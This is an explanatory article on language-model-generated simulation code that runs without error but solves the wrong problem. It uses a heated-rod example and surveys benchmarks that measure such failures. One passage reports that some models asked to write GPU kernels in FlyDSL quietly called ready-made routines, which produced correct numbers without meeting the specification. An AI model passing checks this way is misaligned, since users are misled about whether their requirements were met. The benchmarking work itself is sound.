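# Code that runs but is wrong: how language models' programs break their specifications, and how to measure it

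## How a program can run and still break its specification

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write a program from a description in ordinary language. Engineers and scientists now use them to write simulations, programs that compute how heat, stress, a fluid or a dissolved chemical behaves. They often use a simulation because the experiment would be too expensive or dangerous. Some of these programs stop with an error message, while others run to the end but solve a different problem from the one the user described. The second kind is harder to deal with because its output looks much like that of a correct program.

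A program's specification states what the program should do. A program that runs without error but does not meet its specification is a *false execution*, and one that runs and meets it is a *good execution*. The two are harder to tell apart in simulation than in most programming. Anyone can see at a glance whether a list of names is in order, but people who simulate the temperature inside a machine part usually do so because nobody knows it, so they have no known answer to check the result against. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a nuclear reactor, where silently solving the wrong equation can distort the estimate of how much power the core can sustain.

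### What a specification contains

Most physical simulations solve a partial differential equation, or PDE, which relates a quantity's changes in space to its changes in time. The heat equation is the standard example. Take a rod 1 m long with insulated sides. Its left end stays at 100 °C, its right end loses heat to air at 20 °C, and at the start the whole rod is at 20 °C. The temperature T at each point then obeys

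ρc ∂T/∂t = k ∂²T/∂x² + s

The left-hand side is the heat that the material stores as it warms up. The term with k is conduction, the flow of heat from hotter places to colder ones. The last term, s, is heat generated inside the rod, for instance by an electric current; here it is zero. A specification must first state which terms the equation includes.

Two coefficients describe the rod's material. Its thermal conductivity k is 3 W/m K, and we take ρc, the heat needed to warm a cubic metre by one degree, to be 2 million joules. Both values are roughly those of rock.

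An equation with its coefficients still has infinitely many solutions. The boundary conditions largely determine which one applies by stating what happens at the edges of the region. Idaho National Laboratory's *BCs System*, a page in the manual of the simulation software MOOSE, lists three main types. A Dirichlet condition sets the value at the edge, like the 100 degrees at the rod's left end. A Neumann condition sets the flux, the rate at which heat crosses the edge, and a flux of zero means perfect insulation. A Robin condition ties the value and the flux together. Cooling by air is a Robin condition. Argonne National Laboratory's *ConvectiveFluxFunction* gives the rate of heat loss as h(T − T_air), where h is a heat-transfer coefficient, 2 W/m² K for the rod. The user knows in advance how the right end's temperature and heat loss are related, but not the value of either.

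The specification also needs a geometry, which here is a line 1 m long because the insulated sides make the problem one-dimensional. If the simulation follows a process through time, the specification needs an initial condition too, which is the state the simulation starts from.

The remaining part is the time scheme. In the narrow sense, this means only whether the simulation is steady, solving for a final state that no longer changes, or time-dependent, which engineers call "transient". In the wide sense, it also includes the rule for stepping from one moment to the next and the size of the step. Idaho National Laboratory's *Transient*, another page of the MOOSE manual, gives the defaults for both the rule and the step size. The default rule is implicit Euler, which computes each new state from the rates of change at the end of the step, and the default step size is 1, with no unit assumed.

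The time scheme in the wide sense can change the answer considerably. With the numbers above, the rod's right end should be at about 65.5 degrees after one week. A program that covers the week in a single implicit Euler step runs without an error but gives about 53 degrees. The checking procedure of Song and colleagues records the time scheme only in the narrow sense. It checks whether the file declares a transient run and, if not, records "steady".

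A short specification can be enough to determine the answer. Song and colleagues released MooseBench, a benchmark of 220 simulation tasks in plain words. One of them goes roughly as follows. A substance with diffusivity 0.1 m²/s spreads through an initially empty square with 1 m sides. The left edge stays at zero concentration, a flux of 1 mol/(m² s) enters from the right, and the top and bottom are insulated. The program should simulate 2 seconds in steps of 0.1 seconds. A *physics contract* structures such a description as a list of six entries: the terms of the equation, the boundary conditions, the initial conditions, the coefficients and materials, the time scheme, and the domain.

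### The rod, computed rightly and wrongly

In the steady state the temperature falls along the rod in a straight line, and the heat that arrives at the right end by conduction must equal the heat that the air carries away:

3 × (100 − T) = 2 × (T − 20)

This gives T = 68 degrees, with 96 watts flowing through each square metre of the rod's cross-section.

Suppose a model is given the description "cooled by air at 20 degrees" and writes a condition that fixes the right end at 20 degrees. This mistake is easy to make because the description does mention 20 degrees at that end. The computed end temperature is wrong by 48 degrees. The heat flow rises to 240 watts per square metre, two and a half times the correct figure, so an engineer who used the program to size a cooling system would be badly misled.

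The model might instead get the cooling right but enter 0.3 for the conductivity. The balance becomes 0.3 × (100 − T) = 2 × (T − 20), and the right end settles at about 30.4 degrees. A model might also omit the condition at the right end. The finite-element method, which most of the software discussed here uses, then treats that end as insulated, and the whole rod eventually warms to 100 degrees.

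| Program | Right end, final state | Heat flow, final state |
|---|---|---|
| As specified | 68 °C | 96 W/m² |
| Right end fixed at 20 °C | 20 °C | 240 W/m² |
| Conductivity 0.3 instead of 3 | 30.4 °C | 20.9 W/m² |
| No condition at the right end | 100 °C | 0 W/m² |
| No time derivative | 68 °C, at once | 96 W/m² |

The last row's numbers agree with the first's, but its program leaves out the time derivative, the term on the left of the heat equation. Without that term, nothing in the program stores heat, so it jumps straight to the final state. In reality, after the first hour the heat has travelled only some centimetres into the rod and the right end is still at 20 degrees, while this program already puts it at 68. Whether that counts as an error depends on the specification. The result is good enough for a user who asked only for the final temperature, but not for one who asked how long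 the rod takes to warm up.

All five programs run, and each draws a smooth curve that falls from 100 degrees or stays level. A curve would look odd only to someone who already has an idea of what it should look like.

### What a successful run establishes

How the software works helps explain why no error appears. MOOSE (the Multiphysics Object-Oriented Simulation Environment) is a widely used open-source platform that reads a simulation from a text file listing objects. Each term of the equation is an object of a type called a kernel, so the rod needs one kernel for conduction and one for the time derivative. It also needs two boundary-condition objects, one per end, and a block of material properties that holds the conductivity. Every mistake in the table is a change to one of these objects or a missing object.

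The software first parses the file, checking that it obeys the grammar of the input language. It then creates the objects, each of which must be of a type that MOOSE supports and have its required parameters in valid form. Both 0.3 and 3 pass this check. Next the software divides the rod into small cells, turns the differential equation into a large set of algebraic equations, and starts a solver, which improves a guess step by step until it converges.

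A solver computes a residual, the amount by which its current guess fails to satisfy the equations. It has converged, and stops, when the residual drops below a set tolerance. *What solver convergence looks like*, a page in the manual of the engineering-design package OpenMDAO, mentions tolerances such as 1e-4 or 1e-8. The converged result is correct for the inputs given, but any mistake in those inputs remains. At the right end of the correctly specified rod, the residual is 3 × (100 − T) − 2 × (T − 20), which is zero at 68 degrees. The wrong program uses a Dirichlet condition to fix that end at 20 degrees. Idaho National Laboratory documents that MOOSE can use the difference between the current and desired values as the residual for such a condition. Here that difference is T − 20, which is zero at 20 degrees. Both programs converge, and a tighter tolerance would only bring the wrong program's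 answer closer to 20 degrees.

Software accepts omissions for a different reason, which is that they have a sensible default meaning. MFEM's *Boundary Conditions*, from a finite-element library's manual, explains what happens at an edge with no stated condition. The method rewrites the equation in an integrated form that includes an integral over the boundary. If the file contributes nothing to that integral, its value is zero, which for heat means zero flux. Users routinely rely on this default to avoid writing out every insulated wall, so the library cannot treat a missing condition as an error.

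A missing time derivative can also be legitimate. Idaho National Laboratory describes valid runs that step through "time" without one. An engineer may apply a heavy load to a structure in small increments because the solver cannot handle it all at once, and "time" then only counts the increments. In a joint simulation of heat and stress, it is normal to include a time derivative for temperature but not for stress, because the solid adjusts much faster than the heat moves. MOOSE therefore has no general rule for rejecting the rod program.

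A successful run shows that the file parses, that the solver starts and, if the user lets it finish, that the iteration converges. It cannot show that the file matches the description, because the software never receives the description. It also does not show that the cells are small enough for an accurate answer.

Engineers have long distinguished between verifying a simulation and validating it. Roache (1998), in a paper on fluid dynamics, repeated the established formula that verification is "solving the equations right" and validation is "solving the right equations". Verification is a mathematical check of whether the program solves its stated equations accurately, while validation checks whether those equations describe the real object. A false execution doesn't fit well into either category. The solver may be excellent and the user's equations may describe the rod very well, but the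 input file contains different equations because of an error in translation. Song and colleagues place their check before traditional verification and validation because those methods depend on the input file already encoding the right equations. That was perhaps a fair assumption when a specialist wrote the file by hand, but it is much less safe when a language model writes it from a paragraph of English.

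### Documented cases

The rod example is constructed, but published work reports closely similar mistakes. Song and colleagues present two collections of them, all from simulations run in MOOSE.

One is a gallery of five deliberately altered simulations. The setting is a substance that diffuses through a rectangle, 7 units by 4, with a round cavity of radius 0.65 at its centre. In the intended problem, nothing crosses the cavity wall, the diffusivity varies from place to place, and a source or sink adds or removes substance. Each panel changes a single part of the specification:

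- The cavity wall absorbs the substance where it should block it.
- The source or sink is missing.
- One uniform diffusivity replaces the varying one.
- The program solves the steady problem in place of the time-dependent one.
- The simulation starts from the wrong initial state.

All five programs run and produce plausible pictures. The fields were rescaled for display, which is common practice but hides the absolute concentration, one of the few clues a viewer might have had. The effect of a wrong initial state varies greatly from one problem to another. In the rod, it would hardly matter after a few weeks, because the two ends determine the final temperature whatever the start. In a closed container with no source, the total amount of substance never changes, so a program that starts with the wrong amount still has the wrong amount at the end.

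The authors made these alterations by hand, so the gallery is evidence that such errors can pass unnoticed, but not that language models make them. The other collection comes closer to showing that they do. It contains four heat-flow cases that Song and colleagues describe as a language model's mistakes, though they don't name the model.

In one case, the request was for a simulation of transient heat conduction in a steel rod. The model wrote the kernel for conduction but left out the one for the time derivative. The simulation converged in a single time step and showed no time-dependent behaviour.

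Another request specified convective cooling on the right side, with a heat-transfer coefficient of 2 W/m² K and surroundings at 20 K. The model instead fixed the temperature of that side at 20 K. This is the same mistake as in the rod, but it caused an error of about 80 K near the boundary, compared with 48 in the rod. The size of such an error depends on the rest of the problem, so one cannot rank mistakes by severity just by reading the code. If our rod had a conductivity of 300, as a highly conductive metal has, its right end would settle at 99.5 degrees, and fixing it at 20 would be wrong by almost 80. With a conductivity of 0.3, the error would be only about 10 degrees.

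In the third case, the model again set the conductivity to 0.3 instead of 3. Heat spread ten times more slowly than it should have, but the contour plots looked plausible. The fourth case was a three-dimensional body with an internal heat source that peaked at 80,000 W/m³ at one point and faded around it in a bell curve. The model omitted the source, so the program solved the equation for a body with no internal heating, without reporting an error.

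Real outputs often contain several faults. When GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from April 2025, wrote a file directly from the description of the diffusing substance in the square, it left out the flux from the right and the time derivative, which made the problem steady. With both faults, the solution is zero throughout the square, because the concentration is zero on the left and no substance enters anywhere. A solver would find this solution immediately.

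### Counting false executions, and finding them

Song and colleagues count false executions using an Intent Fidelity Score, a weighted share of the contract's checkpoints that the code satisfies. An output that runs is a good execution if it scores at least 0.85 out of 1, and a false execution if it scores lower.

Both parts of this are approximate. The test for "runs" is lenient because it accepts a program if MOOSE exits normally, if a solve starts before the first error, or if no error appears within two seconds. A program can pass without ever converging, as the authors acknowledge. The threshold also allows real breaches of the specification. Outputs whose only faults were in coefficients or materials scored 0.94 on average, so a rod program with a conductivity of 0.3 could well count as a good execution, even though its right end is nearly 38 degrees too cold and it is a false execution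 in the ordinary sense of the words.

Testers detect false executions in four ways, which do not always agree. The first is to compare the program's output with a trusted answer. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) run generated functions on preset inputs and compare the outputs with those of reference programs. The second is to extract the equations from the code and compare them with the requested ones, as Song and colleagues do. The third is to check the output against mathematical and physical laws that any correct answer must obey, for instance that in the rod's final state as much heat enters on the left as leaves on the right. The fourth is to have experts or a language model grade the program. In *SimBench* (2024), a judging model scores code for the physics simulator Chrono using fixed rules and human guidance.

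## The case for comparing the program's answer with a reference

An engineer who asks for the final temperature at the right end of the rod needs the number 68. It hardly matters to her whether the program found it with finite elements, another numerical method or an exact formula. This is the basic argument for judging a program by its output. Testers compare its numbers with a reference solution from an expert's program or an exact formula, and the program passes if the two agree closely enough, whatever method it uses.

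With this method, testers also don't have to read the code. This matters because two correct simulations can look very different. *CFDLLMBench* (Somasekharan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely generated input files resembled an expert's files for OpenFOAM, a widely used package for simulating fluids. When the models wrote all the files in one go, Claude Haiku 3.5's files scored 0.63 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, but none of its simulations ran. Claude Sonnet 3.5's files scored 0.51, and about 6% of its simulations ran.

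Comparing answers can also catch faults that reading the equations would miss. The program that covers the rod's first week in a single time step has the right equation, coefficients and boundary conditions, but its answer is about 12 degrees too low.

### From short tests to whole simulations

Judging generated code by running it became standard after 2021, when Chen, Tworek and colleagues published the benchmark HumanEval in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. It consists of 164 small Python problems, each with a handful of tests that feed in an input and check the output. Their main measure was pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes all the tests. If a model writes n programs for a problem and c of them pass, the estimate is

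pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n. The fraction is the chance that all k chosen programs are failures. With 4 passes in 10 attempts, pass@1 is 40% and pass@2 is 1 − 15/45, or about 67%. The higher figure is useful only to someone who can tell which of the two attempts is right. A programmer with good tests can do that, but an engineer with no known answer usually cannot.

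HumanEval had too few tests. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), Liu, Xia and colleagues presented EvalPlus, which generates extra test inputs automatically. When they gave HumanEval about 80 times as many tests, pass rates fell by up to 28.9% and some models changed places in the ranking. They also found mistakes in several of HumanEval's reference solutions.

In simulation, a person at first had to do part of the grading. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *MetaOpenFOAM*, graded OpenFOAM simulations from 0 to 4:

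- 0: the software fails to build the grid.
- 1: it builds the grid, but the run fails.
- 2: the simulation runs but does not converge.
- 3: it runs to the specified end time.
- 4: it runs to the end time, and the files meet all the user's requirements.

A script can award grades up to 3, but a person has to award grade 4, because only that grade depends on what the user asked for. In the system under test, several GPT-4o agents divide the work and one reviews errors. The system earned a 4 in 85% of 80 runs, ten on each of eight tasks. It succeeded in every run on four of the tasks, but in only 4 of 10 runs on a task about air circulating in a heated cavity.

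A person can judge 80 runs but would struggle to judge thousands. Somasekharan and colleagues replaced the human judge with a numerical reference. They also ran MetaOpenFOAM with GPT-4o on 110 of their own tasks, and it succeeded on only 9%. Stricter grading explains little of the drop from 85%, since only 17% of the simulations ran at all. Both sets of tasks derive from OpenFOAM's tutorials, so perhaps the gap mainly shows that a success rate from eight examples is unreliable.

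### How close is close enough

Different numerical methods rarely give exactly the same digits, so a tester has to decide how much difference to allow. Somasekharan and colleagues use the normalised mean squared error, or NMSE:

NMSE = Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σy² × 100%

Here y and ŷ are the reference's and the program's values at a point, and the sums run over all points. The accuracy score is 1 if the NMSE is at most 10%, 0.5 if it is above 10% but at most 30%, and 0 if it is higher.

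In 24 of the tasks, the model writes a Python program, which gets two more scores, each 0 or 1. Executability is 1 if the program runs. Convergence is 1 if the error shrinks when the testers use a finer grid and smaller time steps. The success rate is the share of tasks with a 1 on all three scores, except that it leaves out convergence for the OpenFOAM tasks.

A 10% limit on NMSE is quite loose because NMSE squares the errors. The square root of 0.1 is 0.32, so an NMSE of 10% means the program's values typically differ from the reference by about 32% of the reference's size. The authors justify their limit with an engineering rule of thumb that errors below roughly 10% are acceptable, and they apply it to both NMSE and relative error. The rod example shows how much the difference between these two measures matters. The table applies the NMSE formula to the final temperature along the whole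 rod, first in degrees Celsius and then in kelvin, a scale whose zero is 273.15 degrees lower.

| Program | NMSE, Celsius | Accuracy score | NMSE, kelvin | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right end fixed at 20 °C | 10.8% | 0.5 | 0.60% | 1 |
| Conductivity 0.3 instead of 3 | 6.6% | 1 | 0.37% | 1 |
| No condition at the right end | 4.8% | 1 | 0.27% | 1 |

In Celsius, two of the three wrong programs get full marks for accuracy. In kelvin all three do, because the reference values are larger and the same difference is a smaller percentage of them. In the Python tasks, the convergence score would catch these programs, because an error from a wrong coefficient stays at 6.6% however fine the grid is. The success rate for the OpenFOAM tasks has no such check.

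*PDEAgent-Bench* (May 2026), a collection of 645 equation-solving tasks, sets the tolerance for each problem by its difficulty. It first solves the problem with sensible settings and measures the relative error (the square root of the NMSE) of this baseline. A model's program may have up to ten times the baseline's error, which leaves room for a coarser grid or a simpler method. The limit never falls below one part in a million, since some baselines are almost exact. The median limit is 0.23%, and all three wrong rod programs would exceed it by a wide margin in either unit.

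Even so, the rule gives odd results at the extremes. On the hardest problems, the baseline is nearly 5% off, which puts the error limit at 49%. On an easier problem, about a substance that spreads as a current carries it along, a program by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro failed because its error was 0.099% and the limit was 0.090%, though few engineers would object to an error that small.

Any such limit is a choice, but testers can check how much their results depend on it. The best system in CFDLLMBench had a success rate of 33.6% on the 110 OpenFOAM tasks with an NMSE limit of 10%, and its rate would have been 26.4% with a limit of 1%. PDEAgent-Bench varied its factor of ten between 2 and 100. Pass rates rose as the factor grew, but the three best models kept their order. Model rankings seem to depend less on the tolerance than success rates do.

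### Where the programs fail

Comparing a program's answer with a reference catches failures that counting successful runs misses. The best system on the OpenFOAM tasks was Foam-Agent, which looks up similar tutorial files, writes new ones with Claude Sonnet 3.5 and revises them after an error. On the 110 tasks, 84% of its simulations ran, but only 34% succeeded. On 16 harder tasks devised by experts, 63% ran and 25% succeeded. One of these harder tasks gave the exact positions of two square obstacles in a flow, and the agent built the wrong geometry. On the 24 Python tasks, most of the commercial models wrote code that ran more than 60% of the time, yet the best success rate was about 14%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to how current ones perform.

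Somasekharan and colleagues also switched off the step in which Foam-Agent revises its files after an error. The share of simulations that ran fell from 84% to 37%, and the success rate fell from 34% to 20%. The revisions thus more than doubled the number of simulations that ran, but only 40% of those were correct, compared with 54% without revisions. Measuring only whether simulations ran would have greatly overstated the improvement.

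PDEAgent-Bench also records the stage at which each program fails, counting only the earliest. A program must run and return numbers in the required format, then meet the accuracy limit, and then finish within three times the baseline's running time. The models had one attempt per task and wrote programs for three finite-element libraries, two in Python (DOLFINx and Firedrake) and one in C++ (deal.II).

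| Model | DOLFINx, 645 tasks | Firedrake, 510 tasks | deal.II, 313 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.1% | 32.4% | 32.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.8% | 45.9% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.0% | 38.0% | 19.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 23.4% | 22.9% | 16.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.2% | 2.7% | 0.0% |

Weak and strong models fail at different stages. Almost all of DeepSeek V3.2's failures were programs that did not run. The stronger models' programs ran more often, so more of their failures were programs that ran but were inaccurate or too slow. On Firedrake, 40.2% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs ran but missed the accuracy limit, more than the 32.4% that passed.

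*KernelBench* (2025), an earlier benchmark, shows part of the same pattern for GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out a single mathematical operation on a graphics processor. The reasoning models o1 and R1 wrote fewer incorrect kernels than other models, mainly because more of their kernels ran, but all the models had about equal trouble producing the right numbers.

The 40.2% includes near misses, like the one at 0.099%, and programs that solve the right equation on too coarse a grid, so it is not a count of misread specifications. The paper lists several suspected causes but does not separate them: errors in the equations' integrated form, in the boundary conditions, or in the step that transfers the solution to the required output points. The size of an error alone is not enough to identify its source.

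The speed stage, by contrast, makes models look less accurate than they are. On deal.II, 32.3% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs passed and another 35.1% were accurate but too slow, so about two thirds gave an acceptable answer. In one task on the deformation of an elastic solid, its DOLFINx program had an error 35 times smaller than the limit but took 7.5 seconds when 4.8 were allowed. A user who wants to know whether a program solves the right problem should count such cases as successes.

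References can also guide repairs without revealing the answer. In one test, GPT-5.4 had up to three attempts at each task. After a failure, it received the name of the stage it had missed, along with error messages or, in some cases, the size of its error. Its pass rate rose from 46.0% to 59.8% on DOLFINx and from 19.2% to 26.8% on deal.II. Much of the gain came from programs that had previously crashed, so it is unclear how much the comparison with the reference contributed.

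### Grading tests as well as code

Testers can apply the same method to the parts of a simulation. *FEM-Bench* (Mohammadzadeh, Shor and colleagues, 2026; first released December 2025) does this with 33 tasks from a first graduate course in computational mechanics. In each task the model writes one Python function. For example, one task asks for a function that returns a beam's stiffness matrix, a 12-by-12 table of numbers that relates the forces on the beam's ends to the ends' movements. The testers run the function on preset inputs (four sets for the beam) and compare every number with the output of a reference function. The model fails the task if any number differs by more than the tolerance.

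The three strongest of the ten models had five attempts at each task. Gemini 3 Pro solved 30 tasks at least once and 26 every time. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 29 at least once but 16 every time, so a single attempt is weak evidence of whether it can be relied on.

No model solved the three tasks that require it to work out a "geometric stiffness" matrix, which describes how an existing load changes a structure's resistance to bending. The paper notes that formulas for this matrix vary between reference works, which complicates the principle that any correct implementation should count. Unlike a temperature, which has one right value, an intermediate matrix can depend on the convention used, so a valid matrix could differ from the reference. Gemini 3 Pro's failure seems to have been a real error, however, because the paper reports that terms were missing from its matrix.

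A user without a reference needs some other test, and may ask the model to write it. FEM-Bench therefore grades tests too. The model receives a description of the function and a short description of each test it should write. The test must pass on the correct function and fail on faulty versions written by hand. This rules out tests that always pass and tests that always fail.

One faulty version of the beam function swaps the beam's resistance to bending in its two sideways directions. The matrix is still symmetric, as it should be, so a test for symmetry does not detect the swap. Tests on a beam with a square cross-section also miss it, because the two resistances are equal. A good test applies a sideways force to the end of a beam with unequal resistances and compares the movement with the value from the textbook formula.

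GPT-5 wrote the best tests, and an average of 73.8% of them met both conditions. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were close behind. All ten models scored zero for their tests of a function that finds the load at which a frame buckles, though nine of them had written that function correctly when given its components. The authors think physics-based tests may be scarce in the models' training data. A test that meets both conditions may have been tried on only one or two faulty versions, so it could still miss other errors. A later section covers newer FEM-Bench results, from November 2026, on whether a model can find the errors in its own code.

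### What a reference costs

The most obvious objection is that somebody has to produce the reference. The team behind CFDLLMBench included six experts in fluid simulation, and the authors of FEM-Bench wrote all 33 tasks by hand. A cheaper method is to choose the answer first and then work out a problem that has it, which engineers call a manufactured solution. Suppose the steady temperature in a rod with conductivity 3 is to be T = sin(πx), with both ends at zero. The steady heat equation then requires a heat source of

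s = −3 d²T/dx² = 3π² sin(πx)

The tester gives the model this source and the zero temperatures at the ends, but not the sine. PDEAgent-Bench contains 536 problems of this kind. For the other 109, it uses a reference computed on a finer grid or with a more precise method. It discarded cases where this reference differed from its baseline by 5% or more.

Such problems are easy to produce, but they may not resemble engineering work, as PDEAgent-Bench acknowledges. They also do not let an engineer check her program for a new machine part, because she has no reference for it. A model's record on problems with known answers is still evidence about how it will do on the next one. She can reasonably rely on that record when the success rate is close to 100%, but at two thirds she still has to find out whether her own program is correct.

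### What a few inputs miss

EvalPlus showed that a few tests can let wrong programs pass. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) makes the same objection to benchmarks for GPU kernels. KernelBench, for example, tests each kernel on five random inputs of the same size. Sarkar collected 15 correct kernels and 9 with planted bugs, modelled on mistakes that language models are known to make. A benchmark-style check with one input size passed all nine faulty kernels. Sarkar's check, which varies the input size, includes awkward sizes and compares the output with a high-precision reference, caught all nine and passed all 15 correct kernels. With one more correct kernel and one more faulty one added, the verdicts were the same on five types of GPU.

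One of the bugs affects softmax, which turns a row of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. Softmax replaces each number x with eˣ, then divides each result by the sum of the results. The kernel works on blocks of fixed length, so it must pad shorter rows. It should pad them with minus infinity, which adds nothing to the sum because e^(−∞) = 0. The faulty kernel pads them with zeros, each of which adds e⁰ = 1. For a row of three zeros in a block of four, the weights come out as 1/4 when they should be 1/3. A row of 256 numbers fills its block exactly, so the bug has no effect. The kernel failed on 13 of 30 random sizes, 6 of 10 awkward sizes and none of 10 regular ones.

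The softmax case is convincing, but some of the others are less so. One faulty kernel omits a factor of one half, so it returns values twice as large as it should at every size. A check that passes this kernel must have a very loose tolerance or use inputs for which the output is close to zero. Sarkar does blame loose tolerances, but those can simply be tightened. He also points out that, because he planted the bugs himself, his study doesn't measure how often real models make them.

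His remedy is still a comparison with a reference, but on more and better-chosen inputs, so the objection is to how testers carry out the comparison. It matters more for a function that people will reuse with other inputs than for a simulation file, which usually describes a single case. A comparison at 100 by 100 grid points tests that case fairly thoroughly, although a wrong setup can sometimes produce the right answer, as a later section discusses.

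Testing more inputs does not help when the specification also says how the program should work. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) tested six models on writing kernels in a specialised language called FlyDSL. Some models called ready-made routines instead, which gave correct numbers. Kimi-K2.6 produced correct results for 23 operations, but FlyDSL code accounted for most of the processor time in only 10. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro the figures were 18 and 6. Claude Opus 4.7 showed no such gap, with 24 correct operations and 26 that ran mainly in FlyDSL. The researchers could not see this from the outputs, so they had to measure which code the processor was running.

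## The case for comparing the encoded equations with the requested ones

Some mistakes in a simulation's setup don't show in its output. *Reliability by Architecture* (November 2026), a study of AI agents that set up simulations from plain-language requests, describes a test on a model of underground rock. The researchers put seven mistakes, one at a time, into a valid input file and switched off the checks that normally come before a run. Several mistakes, such as a negative stiffness, stopped the solver at start-up. Another made the caprock, the layer that should seal the storage zone, as permeable as the zone itself, so it no longer worked as a seal. That simulation ran to the end, and its output passed the physical checks and matched the correct file's output.

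The file would also have passed a comparison with a reference solution, at least for the quantities the researchers compared, even though anyone who opens it can read the wrong permeability. The mistake could still matter to someone who reuses the file for a longer period or a higher pressure.

Song and colleagues published a method in May 2026 that checks the input file, because a run cannot show which equation the software solved. Their program works out which equation the file encodes and compares it with the one the user asked for, without needing a reference solution or a run. It can also identify the fault, such as a missing flux on the right, whereas a temperature that is 40 degrees too low could have many causes.

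### One term per object

The method depends on the form in which finite-element software handles an equation, called the weak form. Song and colleagues illustrate it with Darcy's equation for the pressure p of a fluid that seeps through porous rock. In one dimension it is

−d/dx (K/μ · dp/dx) = 0

Here K is the permeability, which measures how easily fluid passes through the rock, and μ is the fluid's viscosity. The expression in brackets is the flow with its sign reversed. The equation therefore requires the flow to be the same at every point, with no fluid added or removed along the way.

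To obtain the weak form, one multiplies the equation by a smooth function ψ(x), called a test function, and integrates over the length L of the rock. Integration by parts then moves one of the two derivatives from the pressure to ψ:

∫ (dψ/dx)(K/μ)(dp/dx) dx − [ψ (K/μ)(dp/dx)]₀ᴸ = 0

If this holds for every test function, p also solves the original equation. Software cannot check every function, so it typically uses one tent-shaped function per grid point, which equals 1 at that point and falls to 0 at the neighbouring points. Each function yields one algebraic equation, and the software solves these equations together.

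The integral covers the whole rock, while the bracket involves only its two ends. MOOSE divides the work the same way, with kernels computing the integrals and boundary-condition objects handling the ends. MOOSE's *Step 5*, part of a tutorial in which the reader writes a kernel for this equation, gives a rule for spotting kernels in a weak form, which is to look for terms that contain the gradient of the test function or are integrated over the whole domain.

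The short input file for the Darcy example contains one kernel, DarcyFluxPressure, and two Dirichlet conditions that hold the pressure at a million pascals on the left and zero on the right. A material block sets the permeability to 10⁻¹² m² and the viscosity to 10⁻³ Pa s, about that of water. If the rock were 1 m thick, water would seep through it at a millimetre per second.

The rod from the first section needs four objects:

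| Object in the file | Contribution | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| HeatConductionTimeDerivative | ∫ ψ ρc (∂T/∂t) dx | Heat that the rod stores |
| HeatConduction | ∫ (dψ/dx) k (∂T/∂x) dx | Conduction along the rod |
| ConvectiveHeatFluxBC | ψ h(T − T_air) at the right end | Heat lost to the air |
| DirichletBC | T = 100 at the left end | Fixed temperature |

Each object contributes the same term in every file that uses it, and MOOSE adds these terms together, so the list of objects and their parameters determines the equation. Given the term each object contributes, a program can reconstruct the equation from that list.

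### Reading the equation back

That knowledge is in a mapping table, which Song and colleagues compiled mainly from MOOSE's source code. The table assigns every kernel it covers to an operator type such as "diffusion", "source" or "time derivative". Several kernels can share a type. For example, Diffusion, ADDiffusion and HeatConduction all count as diffusion, so a model isn't penalized for choosing a different one from the expert.

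For most types, the table also records which operations the weak form applies to the unknown and to the test function, and how it combines the results. For conduction, it takes the dot product of their gradients. For a time derivative, it multiplies the time derivative of the unknown by the undifferentiated test function. These descriptions let a person audit the table, but they do not affect the score.

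The reconstruction then takes five steps:

1. The program parses the input file and starts an empty contract.
2. It looks up the file's Executioner, the block that controls the run. If its type is Transient, the program records "transient", and otherwise "steady".
3. It goes through the kernels one by one. If the table covers a kernel, the program adds a term with three parts: the variable, the operator type and the coefficient. If not, it puts the kernel on a separate list and moves on.
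4. It records the type, location and value of each boundary condition, and treats initial conditions and materials in a similar way.
5. It returns the contract together with the grid and the list of unknown kernels.

No language model takes part in these steps, so the same file always produces the same contract. For the correct rod program, the six entries would look like this:

| Entry | Content for the rod |
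|---|---|
| Terms | Time derivative of T; diffusion of T |
| Boundary conditions | Left: fixed value, 100 °C. Right: convective, air at 20 °C |
| Initial condition | 20 °C everywhere |
| Coefficients and materials | k = 3, ρc = 2 million, h = 2 |
| Time scheme | Transient |
| Domain | A line 1 m long |

The fifth entry, the time scheme, does not show whether the file includes a time-derivative kernel. According to the *Transient* page of the MOOSE manual, transient runs usually but not always use such kernels, so a file can have the transient setting without one. If a model leaves the kernel out of an otherwise correct rod file, the contract still lists the time scheme as "transient", which matches the request. The program detects the fault only because a term is missing from the first entry.

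MOOSE's *TimeIntegrator System* lists 16 stepping rules, and all of them count as "transient", whatever the step size. According to MOOSE's *ImplicitEuler* (2024), the default rule is first-order in time, so its error shrinks roughly in proportion to the step. For the rod's first week, seven daily steps bring the right end to about 63.4 degrees and hourly steps to about 65.4, close to the correct 65.5. Both programs have the same contract as the single-step program from the first section, which gives about 53. Some MooseBench tasks specify the step size, so a model could ignore that part of the request without losing points.

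### Where the requested equation comes from

For each benchmark task, the program reads the requested equation from a correct input file written by an expert. An engineer with a new problem has no such file, so a language model writes the contract from her description, and the program compares the generated code with that contract.

The comparison then tests whether the code agrees with the model's reading of the request, which may be wrong. If the model misreads "cooled by air at 20 degrees" as a fixed temperature and writes that into the contract, a file that fixes the right end at 20 degrees would get full marks.

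Song and colleagues expect the approach to help anyway because they think models often understand the physics better than they encode it, which they call the comprehension–generation gap. In one of their tasks, which involves two quantities in a tube, v diffuses and decays, and u forms at a rate proportional to v. The model's contract correctly included this link. But when the model wrote the input file directly from the description, it left the link out and fixed the value of u at the right end instead of setting the flux to zero. The program ran, but u evolved independently of v.

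A broader test weakly supports the same conclusion. Song and colleagues had three models write a contract first and then use it as a checklist for the code, with no feedback on the result. The mean score over 220 tasks rose from 0.744 to 0.800 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.599 to 0.668 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. For GPT-5.4 it rose only from 0.756 to 0.769, which could easily be chance.

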